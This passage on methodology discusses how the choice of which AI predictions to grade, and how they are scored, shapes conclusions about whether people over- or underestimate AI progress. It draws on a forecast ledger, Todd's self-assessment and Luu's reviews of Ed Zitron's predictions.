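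If an estimator's ranges miss high as often as low, widening them is enough. If the misses share a cause and all fall on one side, as Todd's did, the centre of the range has to move too. Todd says he corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The choice of forecasts to grade can determine the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 five had settled and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of this list would conclude that people overestimate AI, the opposite of Todd's conclusion.

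Some of the conflict comes from who is on each list, since bold claims attract attention and are more likely to be wrong. The rest comes from the scoring. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the ledger, but Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. Measuring how late it was, as the interval score does for a range of dates, would let readers compare the two lists.

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu reviewed the predictions of a prominent critic of the AI industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu had also reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022 and found them generally wrong, so Luu has found fault with both optimists and sceptics. Neither review used a random sample of either group.

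An estimator can avoid most of this problem by fixing the list of forecasts, the scoring rule, the scale and the grading date before any answers are known, then scoring every forecast on the list. Forecasts that nobody remembers count as much as famous ones, and those whose deadlines haven't passed stay on the list as unresolved.
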